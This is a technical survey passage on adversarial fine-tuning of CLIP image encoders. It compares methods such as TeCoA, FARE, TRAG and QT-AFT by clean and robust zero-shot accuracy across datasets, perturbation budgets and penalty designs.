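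The margin by which CLIP favors the correct name also depends on which other names are on the list. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested a ViT-B/32 on photographs of insects. With five insect names to choose from, the model classified 81.2% of the photographs correctly. Adding the names of CIFAR-100's other 95 categories reduced this to 57.0%. The paper attributes such errors to the small margin between the correct description and its competitors.

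The condition that Nern and colleagues proved gives a tighter guarantee because it also accounts for the distance between the two text embeddings. If the texts have a similarity of 0.9, their embeddings are 0.45 apart, so the lead in the example changes by at most 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, which is just small enough to protect the 99% confident choice.

Cui and colleagues measured larger shifts than the one in the example. The mean squared distance was 0.161 for FARE and 0.444 for TeCoA, which correspond to typical distances of 0.40 and 0.67. Even under the tighter guarantee, a shift of 0.40 could change the lead by up to 0.18. FARE still keeps most of its accuracy, because this worst case occurs only if the embedding moves directly along the line between the two categories. ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, and a shift of 0.40 in a random direction would typically change the lead by about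 0.008. Fine-tuning does not move embeddings at random, so this is only a rough guide to the usual effect.

As with the condition of Nern and colleagues, the guarantee may be much weaker on images unlike those used in training.

### Results for ViT-L/14

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs, one for each combination of loss (TeCoA or FARE) and perturbation budget (2/255 or 4/255). All four runs used ten-step PGD and the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size, so models trained at the same budget differ only in the loss. The learning rate may slightly favour FARE, because the researchers chose it by testing FARE on a smaller model, partly based on average accuracy on the same zero-shot datasets.

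They measured clean accuracy on all test images of 13 zero-shot datasets, and robust accuracy on 1,000 images from each. Their attack consisted of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, with 100 steps each. The means over the 13 datasets were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss relative to CLIP | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
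| TeCoA-2 | 60.0% | 13.1 points | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 67.0% | 6.1 points | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2% | 18.9 points | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 61.1% | 12.0 points | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The original CLIP's accuracies on the 13 datasets average 72.9%. The published figure probably includes ImageNet, which raises the average to 73.1%. The difference is too small to matter here.

Under attack at a budget of 2/255, the four robust models' accuracies are within 4 points of one another, while their clean accuracies span almost 13 points. FARE-4 is more accurate than TeCoA-2 on clean images and under attack at both budgets, even though it was trained on stronger attacks. TeCoA-2 leads FARE-2 by only half a point at 2/255, and FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by only half a point at 4/255. With 1,000 images per dataset, differences that small could be due to chance in which images were chosen.

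The clean accuracies on the individual datasets follow in order of average loss, with the largest first.

| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA-2 | FARE-2 | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| Flowers (species) | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| Cars (makes and models) | 77.9 | 50.1 | 70.5 | 37.9 | 63.8 |
| Aircraft (models) | 31.8 | 14.0 | 26.7 | 11.8 | 22.0 |
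| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs, 100 categories) | 71.1 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 50.3 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs, 10 categories) | 95.2 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 43.8 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 93.2 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 76.1 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 87.9 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| STL-10 (common objects and animals) | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 93.4 | 96.0 |
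| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.6 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 52.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CalTech (common objects) | 83.3 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 78.4 | 84.7 |
| ImageNet (source dataset, not zero-shot) | 74.9 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 70.4 |

EuroSAT accounts for almost half of FARE-2's average loss. Without it, the mean loss drops from about 6 points to 3.3. The median loss over all 13 datasets is 2.4 points. TeCoA-4's losses are spread across more datasets, with a median of 17.1 points and losses of about 40 points on cars, flowers and satellite images. Both FARE models became slightly more accurate than the original CLIP on CalTech.

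The small loss on PCAM says little about robustness, because it has two categories and the original CLIP was already close to guessing.

TeCoA-2 gained 5.3 points on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, and lost accuracy on every zero-shot dataset. Counting ImageNet would reduce its average loss from about 13 points to under 12. Schlarmann and colleagues did not include a control model fine-tuned on clean images, so forgetting could account for part of these losses.

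Robust accuracy is just as uneven. At 2/255, FARE-4 scored 89.6% on STL-10, 30.0% on Cars, 12.8% on EuroSAT and 8.2% on Aircraft. EuroSAT has ten categories of similar size, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 10% there, with or without an attack. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore added almost no useful robustness on EuroSAT, the dataset where it reduced clean accuracy the most. The robust figures for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 are not directly comparable with the others, because the attacks changed those images at their original small size. On a CIFAR image, the attacker controls 3,072 values instead of 150,528.

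### Fine-grained categories

TeCoA reduced accuracy far more on datasets that require fine distinctions than on datasets of common objects. TeCoA-2 lost an average of 21.6 points on Cars, Flowers, Aircraft and Pets, and 4.5 on CalTech, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. For FARE-2, the average losses were 5.8 and 1.7 points.

The same four fine-grained datasets also account for about 70% of FARE's total lead in clean accuracy over TeCoA at 2/255 and 74% at 4/255. On Cars, for example, TeCoA-4 fell to 37.9% and FARE-4 only to 63.8%. The two models trained on the same images for the same number of steps, so the difference must come from the loss. One would expect this if training on ImageNet labels merges subtypes that ImageNet does not distinguish.

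Small leads could explain the same pattern. The names of two similar cars probably have similar text embeddings, so a modest shift of the image embedding can change the answer, whereas "ship" and "horse" are far apart. TeCoA shifts embeddings further than FARE, so it would cause more of these errors even if it did not merge subtypes. Both mechanisms are conjecture. One could test the effect of small leads by measuring the original CLIP's lead on each image and checking whether the robust encoders misclassify images with equal leads equally often across datasets.

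Cui and colleagues later retrained TeCoA and FARE at 2/255 on a ViT-B/32 and tested them on 12 datasets of the same kinds. For each method, the three largest accuracy losses were again on EuroSAT, Flowers and Cars. They also tested Food-101, a dataset of food photos, where TeCoA reduced clean accuracy from 83.5% to 41.8% and FARE reduced it to 64.7%.

### Satellite images

EuroSAT is the clearest exception to FARE's advantage. Both FARE models did worse on it than the TeCoA models trained at the same perturbation budget. Keeping CLIP's embeddings stable on ImageNet photographs evidently did not preserve what it needs to classify land use in satellite images.

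Other studies have found the same collapse:

- Cui and colleagues compared seven adversarial fine-tuning methods, including their own. EuroSAT accuracy fell from 43.7% to between 11.1% and 22.9%.
- In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), where the source dataset was TinyImageNet, six adversarially fine-tuned models scored between 16.4% and 21.1%, down from 42.6%.
- *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports a FARE model that lost only 2.6 points on average over 14 datasets. Its largest loss, 9.6 points, was on EuroSAT.

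The effect therefore occurs with more than one model, method and source dataset, but its cause is less certain. One possible cause is that satellite images look unlike ImageNet photographs, and FARE does not train the encoder to preserve their embeddings. Another is that land-use categories such as pasture and annual crops may differ mainly in faint textures, which an encoder responds to less after adversarial training. These studies do not directly test either explanation.

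Some evidence suggests that CLIP's answers on EuroSAT are unstable to begin with. *Diversifying Counterattacks* proposes a test-time defence that modifies only the image. This defence raised clean accuracy on EuroSAT by 10.4 points but lowered it by 1 to 2 points on Flowers, Aircraft and Country211 (photographs sorted by country). If small changes to the image can improve accuracy this much without any training, many EuroSAT images probably lie close to a boundary between categories, and a shift in the embeddings could just as easily lower accuracy.

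EuroSAT is the only satellite dataset in any of these comparisons. Its accuracy loss could come from the overhead view, the wording of its category names, or its small images (64 pixels wide).

### Low resolution and overlap with ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 allow a closer look at resolution, because they share nine of their ten categories. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10 images are 96. The clean-accuracy losses relative to the original CLIP were:

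| Model | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA-2 | 7.7 points | 3.2 points |
| FARE-2 | 5.7 points | 0.8 points |
| TeCoA-4 | 15.6 points | 5.9 points |
| FARE-4 | 17.5 points | 3.3 points |

Accuracy fell at least twice as much on CIFAR-10 as on STL-10 in every case, and about five times as much with FARE-4. The two datasets have nearly the same categories, so fine distinctions between categories cannot explain the gap. CIFAR-10's low resolution is a plausible cause, because a 32-pixel image enlarged to 224 pixels is much blurrier than a typical ImageNet photograph. But STL-10's images come from the wider ImageNet collection and CIFAR-10's do not, so they also differ in how closely they resemble the fine-tuning images. Shrinking STL-10 images to 32 pixels and retesting the same models would separate the two effects.

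Overlap with ImageNet's categories may explain why accuracy fell less on Pets than on the other fine-grained datasets. Over a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, while very few are flowers. FARE-4 lost 6.1 points on Pets and 21.1 on Flowers. Accuracy also fell little on STL-10 and CalTech, which consist largely of objects and animals that ImageNet covers, and on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of exactly ImageNet's categories.

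Models can lose substantial accuracy even on datasets that overlap with ImageNet. All ten CIFAR-10 categories have close relatives in ImageNet, yet both models trained at 4/255 lost more than 15 points on CIFAR-10. TeCoA-2 lost 13.2 points on Pets, although it was trained on labelled pictures of many of the same dog breeds. ImageNet has far fewer cat breeds, so the errors may lie mostly among the cats, but the published accuracies do not separate cats from dogs. A lack of overlap does not always mean a severe loss either. ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals, yet FARE-2 lost only 5.2 points on the textures in DTD, less than on Cars or Flowers.

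## Experiments that vary the perturbation budget

Training against stronger attacks lowers clean accuracy more. With FARE, the drop grows roughly in proportion to the training budget. With TeCoA, the drop is already large at 1/255, the smallest budget in these studies, and then grows more slowly.

### Training budgets from 1/255 to 4/255

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a separate ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at each of four budgets (1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255) and attacked each model at its own training budget. They did this for seven methods, including their own TRAG, which penalizes shifts of the image embedding most in directions that change its match with text. Another of the seven is PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which adds penalties on changed predictions to TeCoA's loss.

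The original CLIP averages 65.60% clean accuracy over the 16 test datasets. The table gives the robust models' averages, with the percentage points lost from the previous budget in brackets.

| Training budget | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.31 (9.29) | 59.58 (6.02) | 61.90 (3.70) | 63.66 (1.94) |
| 2/255 | 49.20 (7.11) | 54.08 (5.50) | 57.09 (4.81) | 59.60 (4.06) |
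| 3/255 | 42.87 (6.33) | 46.29 (7.79) | 52.46 (4.63) | 56.35 (3.25) |
| 4/255 | 37.45 (5.42) | 42.01 (4.28) | 47.74 (4.72) | 54.55 (1.80) |
| Total loss | 28.15 | 23.59 | 17.86 | 11.05 |

FARE's accuracy falls almost linearly as the perturbation budget grows. After the first step, each additional 1/255 lowers it by 4.6 to 4.8 points. TeCoA's accuracy falls less evenly, with a third of the total loss in the first step and less in each later one. The other three methods lost between 16.6 and 21.7 points at 4/255.

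TRAG's curve appears to flatten at the end, but only one step shows this. PMG-AFT's loss per step goes from 5.5 to 7.8 and then to 4.3 points, so a step can probably differ from its neighbours by a few points for reasons unrelated to the budget.

Schlarmann and colleagues found the same patterns for ViT-L/14. FARE lost about 3 points of accuracy per 1/255 of perturbation at both training budgets, 2/255 and 4/255. TeCoA lost more than twice as much accuracy when the budget rose from 0 to 2/255 as when it rose from 2/255 to 4/255.

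The heights of the curves are harder to compare than their shapes because Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten epochs, FARE for two and TRAG for five. Their averages also include ImageNet, the source dataset, where TRAG's training on labels raised accuracy from 61.89% to 71.16%. Excluding ImageNet increases TRAG's accuracy loss at 2/255 from 6.0 points to 7.0 and reduces its lead over FARE from 2.5 points to 1.7.

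According to *LORE* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning quickly moves the embeddings of clean images away from their original positions, and larger budgets reduce accuracy more because they move the embeddings further. The paper's method limits that distance throughout training. At a budget of 2/255, the method averaged 57.0% clean accuracy over 13 zero-shot datasets, compared with 54.1% for FARE and 64.0% for the original CLIP.

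Contrary to these results, Wang and colleagues found clean accuracy "almost unaffected" on several datasets when they raised the training and test budget from 1/255 to 4/255. When Cui and colleagues retrained PMG-AFT, its clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points over the same range. The source datasets differ (TinyImageNet and ImageNet), but a weak training attack may explain more of the discrepancy. At 1/255, the original CLIP kept an average accuracy of 17.38% under Wang and colleagues' PGD attack but 1.74% under AutoAttack. An attack with few or small steps may not use all of a larger budget, in which case training at a nominal 4/255 is not much harder than at 1/255.

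### Fine-tuning with a budget of zero

With a perturbation budget of zero, FARE's training loss is the distance between an image's new and original embeddings. That distance is zero before training begins, so training should not change the encoder, and FARE's curve should start at the original CLIP's accuracy. TeCoA becomes ordinary supervised training on the source dataset, which can still cause forgetting, so its curve may start well below that accuracy. This would explain why TeCoA loses so much accuracy in its first step.

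Wang and colleagues measured this starting point on TinyImageNet. They fine-tuned one ViT-B/32 on clean images and others at 1/255.

| Model | Mean clean accuracy, 16 datasets |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 54.76% |
| TeCoA at 1/255 | 46.99% |
| PMG-AFT at 1/255 | 55.71% |

Fine-tuning on clean images alone accounts for 5.2 points of TeCoA's 13.0-point loss in zero-shot accuracy. PMG-AFT was slightly more accurate than the model fine-tuned on clean images, so its penalties apparently prevented more loss from forgetting than the attacks caused. Both ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights away from the original CLIP, but adversarial fine-tuning moved them further.

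The split between forgetting and robustness may be different for ImageNet, which has five times as many categories as TinyImageNet and larger images.

### Training at one budget and testing at another

In the sweep by Cui and colleagues, FARE's robust accuracy falls from 38.66% at 1/255 to 17.88% at 4/255. The test attack also became stronger, so the drop does not mean that training at 4/255 produced a less robust model. Measuring the effect of a larger training budget requires keeping the test budget fixed.

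Schlarmann and colleagues provide such figures for FARE on a ViT-B/32, averaged over 13 zero-shot datasets.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 64.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 60.5% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| 4/255 | 48.6% | 33.7% | 21.9% |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points and raises robust accuracy against attacks at 2/255 by 20.1 points. Increasing the training budget to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 11.9 points and raises robust accuracy against the same attacks by another 13.6. Against attacks at 4/255, training at 1/255 raises robust accuracy by only 2.9 points, and increasing the budget to 4/255 adds another 19.0. How much clean accuracy is worth giving up therefore depends on how strong the expected attacks are.

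Schlarmann and colleagues remark that training at 2/255 is enough for "non-trivial robustness" at 4/255, while clean accuracy stays close to the original CLIP's. Their ViT-L/14 models trained at 2/255 kept 20.5% (FARE) and 27.0% (TeCoA) accuracy under attack at 4/255. When the researchers tried to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence at 4/255, they succeeded in 3 of 150 attempts with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and in 5 of 150 with the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255. They never succeeded with either encoder trained at 4/255.

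Training above the test budget has less consistent effects. Doubling FARE's training budget to 4/255 raised its robust accuracy at 2/255 by 2.8 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 5.9 points. The same change lowered TeCoA's robust accuracy at 2/255 by 1.3 points and its clean accuracy by 5.8 points.

Some robustness carries over to larger attacks because, after a small attack, the correct category may still lead the others by enough to withstand a larger one. In *TIMA*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much further this lead shrinks when the attack budget grows from 1/255 to 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. For each larger budget, the additional reduction stayed about the same throughout training. If training at 1/255 produces a larger lead, more of it should therefore remain under a stronger attack. For this reason, their method trains the model to beat the most confusable categories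 by an extra margin, which is larger when two category names have similar text embeddings.

### Changing the learning rate

The learning rate scales how far each training step moves the weights. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two learning rates for training a ViT-B/32 with FARE at 4/255, keeping everything else the same.

| | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot datasets, clean | 48.6% | 44.4% |
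| Zero-shot datasets, robust at 2/255 | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| Zero-shot datasets, robust at 4/255 | 21.9% | 23.8% |
| ImageNet, clean | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet, robust at 2/255 | 29.6% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet, robust at 4/255 | 14.8% | 20.2% |

The higher rate lowered zero-shot clean accuracy by 4.2 points. It raised zero-shot robust accuracy by 1.9 points at 4/255 but slightly lowered it at 2/255. At 4/255, about 2.2 clean points were lost for each robust point gained. This is a worse tradeoff than raising the training budget from 1/255 to 4/255 at the lower rate, which lost about 0.6 clean points for each robust point gained at 4/255.

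On ImageNet, the higher learning rate improved all three accuracies. Someone who tested only on ImageNet would choose it and miss the accuracy lost on other datasets. This pattern is consistent with forgetting, where larger steps adapt the encoder better to ImageNet but erase more of what it needs for other datasets.

Some settings barely move a model along the tradeoff. A tenfold change in weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, changed the zero-shot averages by at most 0.2 points. Measuring FARE's distance as a sum of absolute rather than squared differences also changed them by at most 0.2 points.

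### Penalty weights and weight interpolation

Methods with a penalty offer a more direct control. Their loss has the form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{penalty}}$$

where the first term rewards correct answers on attacked images and the second penalizes departures from the original CLIP. Cui and colleagues varied λ for TRAG at 2/255 and found that a larger λ raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Over the whole range they tested, both accuracies stayed above those of the six competing methods. They settled on λ = 15.

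PMG-AFT has two penalties. The first keeps the model's predictions on an attacked image close to the original CLIP's predictions on the same attacked image. The second keeps the model's predictions on the attacked and clean versions of an image close to each other. Wang and colleagues added the penalties one at a time.

| Loss | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA alone | 46.99% | 26.96% |
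| With the first penalty | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both penalties | 55.72% | 32.04% |

Adding the first penalty improved both clean and robust accuracy. Adding the second lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points. The robust accuracy figures come from the weak PGD attack described above, so their absolute values are probably too high.

Weight interpolation works after training has finished. It mixes the original and robust encoders weight by weight:

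$$\theta_w = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{CLIP}} + w\,\theta_{\text{robust}}$$

At w = 0 the result is the original CLIP, and at w = 1 it is the robust model. Each value in between gives another encoder without further training, so evaluating the whole path requires only testing. An equal mixture of the two models may not have accuracies halfway between theirs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

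Wang and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with interpolation and found that PMG-AFT had higher clean and robust accuracy. However, they plotted only one interpolation mixture. A different mixture might have had higher clean accuracy than PMG-AFT, higher robust accuracy, or possibly both.

### Comparing tradeoff curves

If a new method has higher clean accuracy than an old one but lower robust accuracy, it may be better, or the old method could make the same trade-off with a smaller perturbation budget in training. A single pair of accuracies for each method cannot show which method is better unless one model is at least as good on both.

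A tradeoff curve can distinguish a better method from a change in settings. Researchers train each method at several perturbation budgets or penalty weights, test every model with the same attack, and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Changing a setting moves a model along its method's curve, while a real improvement shifts the curve outward, giving higher clean accuracy at the same level of robustness.

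The ViT-L/14 models of Schlarmann and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. Under attack at 4/255, FARE-2 has 7.0 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA-2 but 6.5 points less robust accuracy, so neither is better on both measures. FARE-4 beats TeCoA-2 on both, which means FARE has the better trade-off at that level of robustness. Linear interpolation between the two FARE models gives a clean accuracy of about 63.8% at TeCoA-2's robust accuracy of 27.0%. FARE's advantage at equal robustness is then 3.8 points, a little over half the 7.0-point gap between FARE-2 and TeCoA-2, which were trained at the same budget. With attacks at 2/255, the same calculation gives an advantage of about 5.9 points.

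With only two models per method, these are estimates, and the true curve between them may bend in either direction. The sweep by Cui and colleagues covers four budgets but doesn't give a better curve, because it measures robust accuracy with a different test attack at each budget. Methods can still be compared within a budget. TRAG beat all six competitors on both clean and robust accuracy at every budget, and its lead in clean accuracy over the best of them grew from 1.8 points at 1/255 to 5.6 at 4/255. At 1/255, PMG-AFT had 4.1 points more robust accuracy than FARE but 2.3 points less clean accuracy, so neither is clearly better.

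### Attacks above 4/255 and other limits

None of these studies reports the clean accuracy lost by training above 4/255. Ma and colleagues tested at 8/255 but trained at 1/255, and a stronger test attack does not change clean accuracy. With a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, their method averaged 21.65% robust accuracy at 8/255 over 14 datasets, compared with 8.35% for TeCoA and 5.43% for PMG-AFT.

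The original CLIP scored 6.57% in the same test, higher than PMG-AFT. Stronger attacks reduce the original CLIP's accuracy to zero at a quarter of that budget, so the attack used here must have missed many harmful changes. The 21.65% figure is best read as a loose upper bound.

All the budgets above limit the change to each pixel value separately. A budget can instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of an image by 2/255 gives a length of about 3.04. An attacker allowed that length could instead change only nine values, each from 0 to 1. Adversarial fine-tuning with a cap on the change to each pixel value never includes such concentrated changes, so the clean accuracy it loses may differ from the clean accuracy lost when a model is trained to resist them.

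## Controlled comparisons of penalties that preserve the original model

Penalties that keep a fine-tuned encoder close to the original CLIP can compare the two encoders' image embeddings, their probabilities for a list of categories, or the parts of an image that each encoder matches to a word. With the same model, fine-tuning images and perturbation budget, the choice of penalty can change mean clean accuracy by seven points.

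In the formulas below, x is a clean image, x′ is its attacked version and y is its correct category. The original encoder gives the image embedding r₀ and the fine-tuned encoder gives r_θ, both scaled to length 1. The text embedding of category j is s_j, and the two encoders' category probabilities are p₀ and p_θ. Several penalties use the KL divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

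$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

It is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

### Embeddings, predictions and softened labels

Feature matching penalizes the distance between the embeddings themselves:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \big\|r_\theta(x') - r_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE trains on this distance alone, without scaling the embeddings to length 1. Other methods add it to a classification loss. Feature matching protects everything in the embedding, including details not described by any category name in the training data. The encoder must change to become robust, but feature matching penalizes all changes of the same size equally, whether or not they affect the embedding's match with any text.

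Prediction matching compares probabilities instead. PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds two such penalties to TeCoA's loss:

$$L_{\text{PMG}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

with α = β = 1. In the first penalty, the original CLIP also receives the attacked image. This may seem odd, since CLIP has almost no resistance to attack, but the attack exploits the weights of the fine-tuned encoder and may do less harm to the original once the two have drifted apart. The penalties protect the probabilities of the source dataset's categories and, like TeCoA's loss, leave free any change in the embedding that does not alter them.

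AGFT, an earlier method from the group behind TRAG, replaces the correct label with the original CLIP's own probabilities, softened by a higher temperature. A loss of this kind usually has the form

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_j q_j \log p_\theta(j\,|\,x'), \qquad q_j = \frac{\exp\big(r_0(x)\cdot s_j/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(r_0(x)\cdot s_k/T\big)}$$

where T is the temperature. In the invented example of the cat photograph, CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01 gives 88% for "cat", 12% for "dog" and almost nothing for "car". A temperature of 0.05 gives 54%, 37% and 9%. The softened targets thus also teach the model that the photograph looks more like a dog than a car, which an ordinary label does not. Like PMG-AFT's penalties, they cover only the categories on the list.

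### Attention maps and captions

A Vision Transformer produces one vector for each image patch before combining them into a single embedding. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, multiply each patch's vector by the text embedding of the correct category. For a ViT-B/32, this gives a 7 by 7 map A(x) of where the image matches the word. In their examples, an attack moved the bright area of this map from an animal's head to the background or to another object. Their method, TGA-ZSR, penalizes such shifts:

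$$L_{\text{TGA}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\,\|A_\theta(x') - A_0(x)\|_2 + \beta\,\|A_\theta(x) - A_0(x)\|_2$$

The first penalty keeps the map of the attacked image close to the original CLIP's map of the clean image. The second keeps the fine-tuned encoder's map of the clean image close to that same original map. Both preserve where the image matches the correct name but don't involve the wrong names, so a cat image could become as similar to "dog" as to "cat" without any change in its "cat" map.

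Yu and colleagues added the penalties one at a time to a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on TinyImageNet at 1/255, and tested it with 100-step PGD.

| Loss | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 44.97% | 29.45% |
| With the first penalty | 49.96% | 31.71% |
| With both penalties | 56.48% | 41.96% |

Replacing the text-guided maps with maps from Grad-CAM gave a clean accuracy of 45.02%, almost the same as the classification loss alone. Grad-CAM is a common way of locating the image regions that influence a classifier. The benefit therefore comes from the link to the text, not from simply keeping attention in place.

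QT-AFT, the method of *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, uses captions. A separate image-and-text model first describes each ImageNet photograph in about 50 words. The loss then combines FARE with CLIP's original contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{QT}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\big\|f_\theta(x'_i) - f_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2 - \lambda \log\frac{\exp\big(r_\theta(x'_i)\cdot g_i/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(r_\theta(x'_i)\cdot g_j/\tau\big)}\right]$$

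Here f is the embedding before scaling, g_i is the text embedding of image i's caption scaled to length 1, N is the batch size, and λ is 10. The attacks during training maximize the same loss, so they push an image away from everything its caption describes. An attack based on the class label lowered the mean similarity between images and their captions from 0.313 to 0.203, and QT-AFT's attack lowered it to 0.091. The second term protects properties that captions tend to mention, such as colours and surroundings. Only the FARE term protects details that the caption omits.

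Comparing captions with labels within this loss shows how labels can harm zero-shot accuracy. The model was a ViT-B/16, trained and tested at 4/255. The zero-shot columns show means over 16 datasets.

| Second term | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, robust | ImageNet, clean | Cars, clean | Food-101, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.3% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| Class labels | 49.7% | 23.3% | 58.0% | 27.4% | 33.0% |
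| Captions | 51.6% | 25.8% | 51.9% | 40.1% | 44.2% |

Labels raised accuracy on ImageNet by 7.4 points but lowered it by more than 11 points on both Cars and Food-101. Captions avoided these losses. Shuffling the words of the captions reduced mean clean accuracy from 51.6% to 49.9%, and removing only the adjectives and adverbs reduced it to 51.1%.

### Which directions each penalty guards

Cui and colleagues compare feature matching and prediction matching using the drift of the image embedding, Δr = r_θ(x′) − r₀(x). The drift changes category i's lead over category j by (s_i − s_j) · Δr, as in the earlier cat photograph example.

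Feature matching depends only on length. Its penalty is the squared length of Δr, which they write as

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \Delta r^{\top} I\, \Delta r$$

where I is the identity matrix, which gives every direction a weight of 1.

For prediction matching, they analyze the divergence D_KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) over a fixed list of categories. The score of category j, before the softmax, is s_j · r/τ. The drift adds s_j · Δr/τ to it. If it adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same, so only differences between these additions matter. With no drift, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so it has no linear term there. For small drifts it is approximately quadratic, and equals half the variance of the added scores, with the categories weighted by their original probabilities. Writing the variance in terms of pairs gives

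$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\, p_j \big((s_i - s_j)\cdot\Delta r\big)^2$$

where p_i is the original probability of category i. Each pair of categories adds a penalty along the line between their text embeddings, weighted by the product of their probabilities. A drift at right angles to all these lines costs nothing to this order of approximation.

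The number of unpenalized directions depends on the list of class names. The differences between K name embeddings span at most K − 1 dimensions, so TinyImageNet's 200 names leave at least 313 of a ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions unpenalized. ImageNet's 1,000 names could cover all 512, but the products of class probabilities still concentrate the penalty on a few dimensions for each image.

PMG-AFT differs slightly from this analysis. It reverses the order of the two probability lists, which doesn't affect the quadratic approximation. It also takes the original CLIP's predictions on the attacked image, so the drift is measured from the original embedding of the attacked image, not the clean image.

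### A two-dimensional example

We can consider only two perpendicular directions of drift. One separates "cat" from "dog", which are both on the training list, and the other separates "tabby" from "Siamese", which are not. We assume that the two text embeddings in each pair are 0.4 apart, that the original CLIP gives the image an 88% probability of being "cat" and 12% of being "dog", and that τ is 0.01.

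| Drift | Change in cat–dog lead | Change in tabby–Siamese lead | Feature matching penalty | Prediction matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 in the first direction | 0.008 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.034 |
| 0.02 in the second direction | 0 | 0.008 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The penalties in the last two columns are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a column. A change of 0.008 in the lead can lower the probability of "cat" from 88% to 77%. Prediction matching penalizes this change but not an equally large one between the two breeds, while feature matching penalizes both equally.

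If CLIP is 99.9% sure of "cat", the product of the two probabilities falls from about 0.106 to 0.001, and the prediction matching penalty for the same drift falls to about a hundredth of its previous value. The smaller penalty is reasonable for that image, because the lead of "cat" is large enough that the drift won't change the prediction. But the same direction may separate two similar categories in another dataset, where the lead is smaller.

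### How TRAG distributes the penalty

TRAG gives every relevant direction some weight and the most important ones more. Continuing the example, suppose text embeddings typically vary by 0.3 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The mean squared variations are then k₁ = 0.09 and k₂ = 0.01. For a drift of a in the first direction and b in the second, the penalty is q₁a² + q₂b², where the weights q₁ and q₂ must add up to 2.

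Cui and colleagues ask how much a drift with a penalty of at most 1 can change the difference between an image's similarities to two neighbouring texts. For each variation in the text, they take the largest squared change, then average over the variations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is k₁/q₁ + k₂/q₂.

| Weights q₁ and q₂ | Average worst-case change, squared |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (feature matching) | 0.10 |
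| 2 and 0 (one direction only) | unlimited |
| 1.8 and 0.2 (proportional to k) | 0.10 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 (proportional to √k) | 0.08 |

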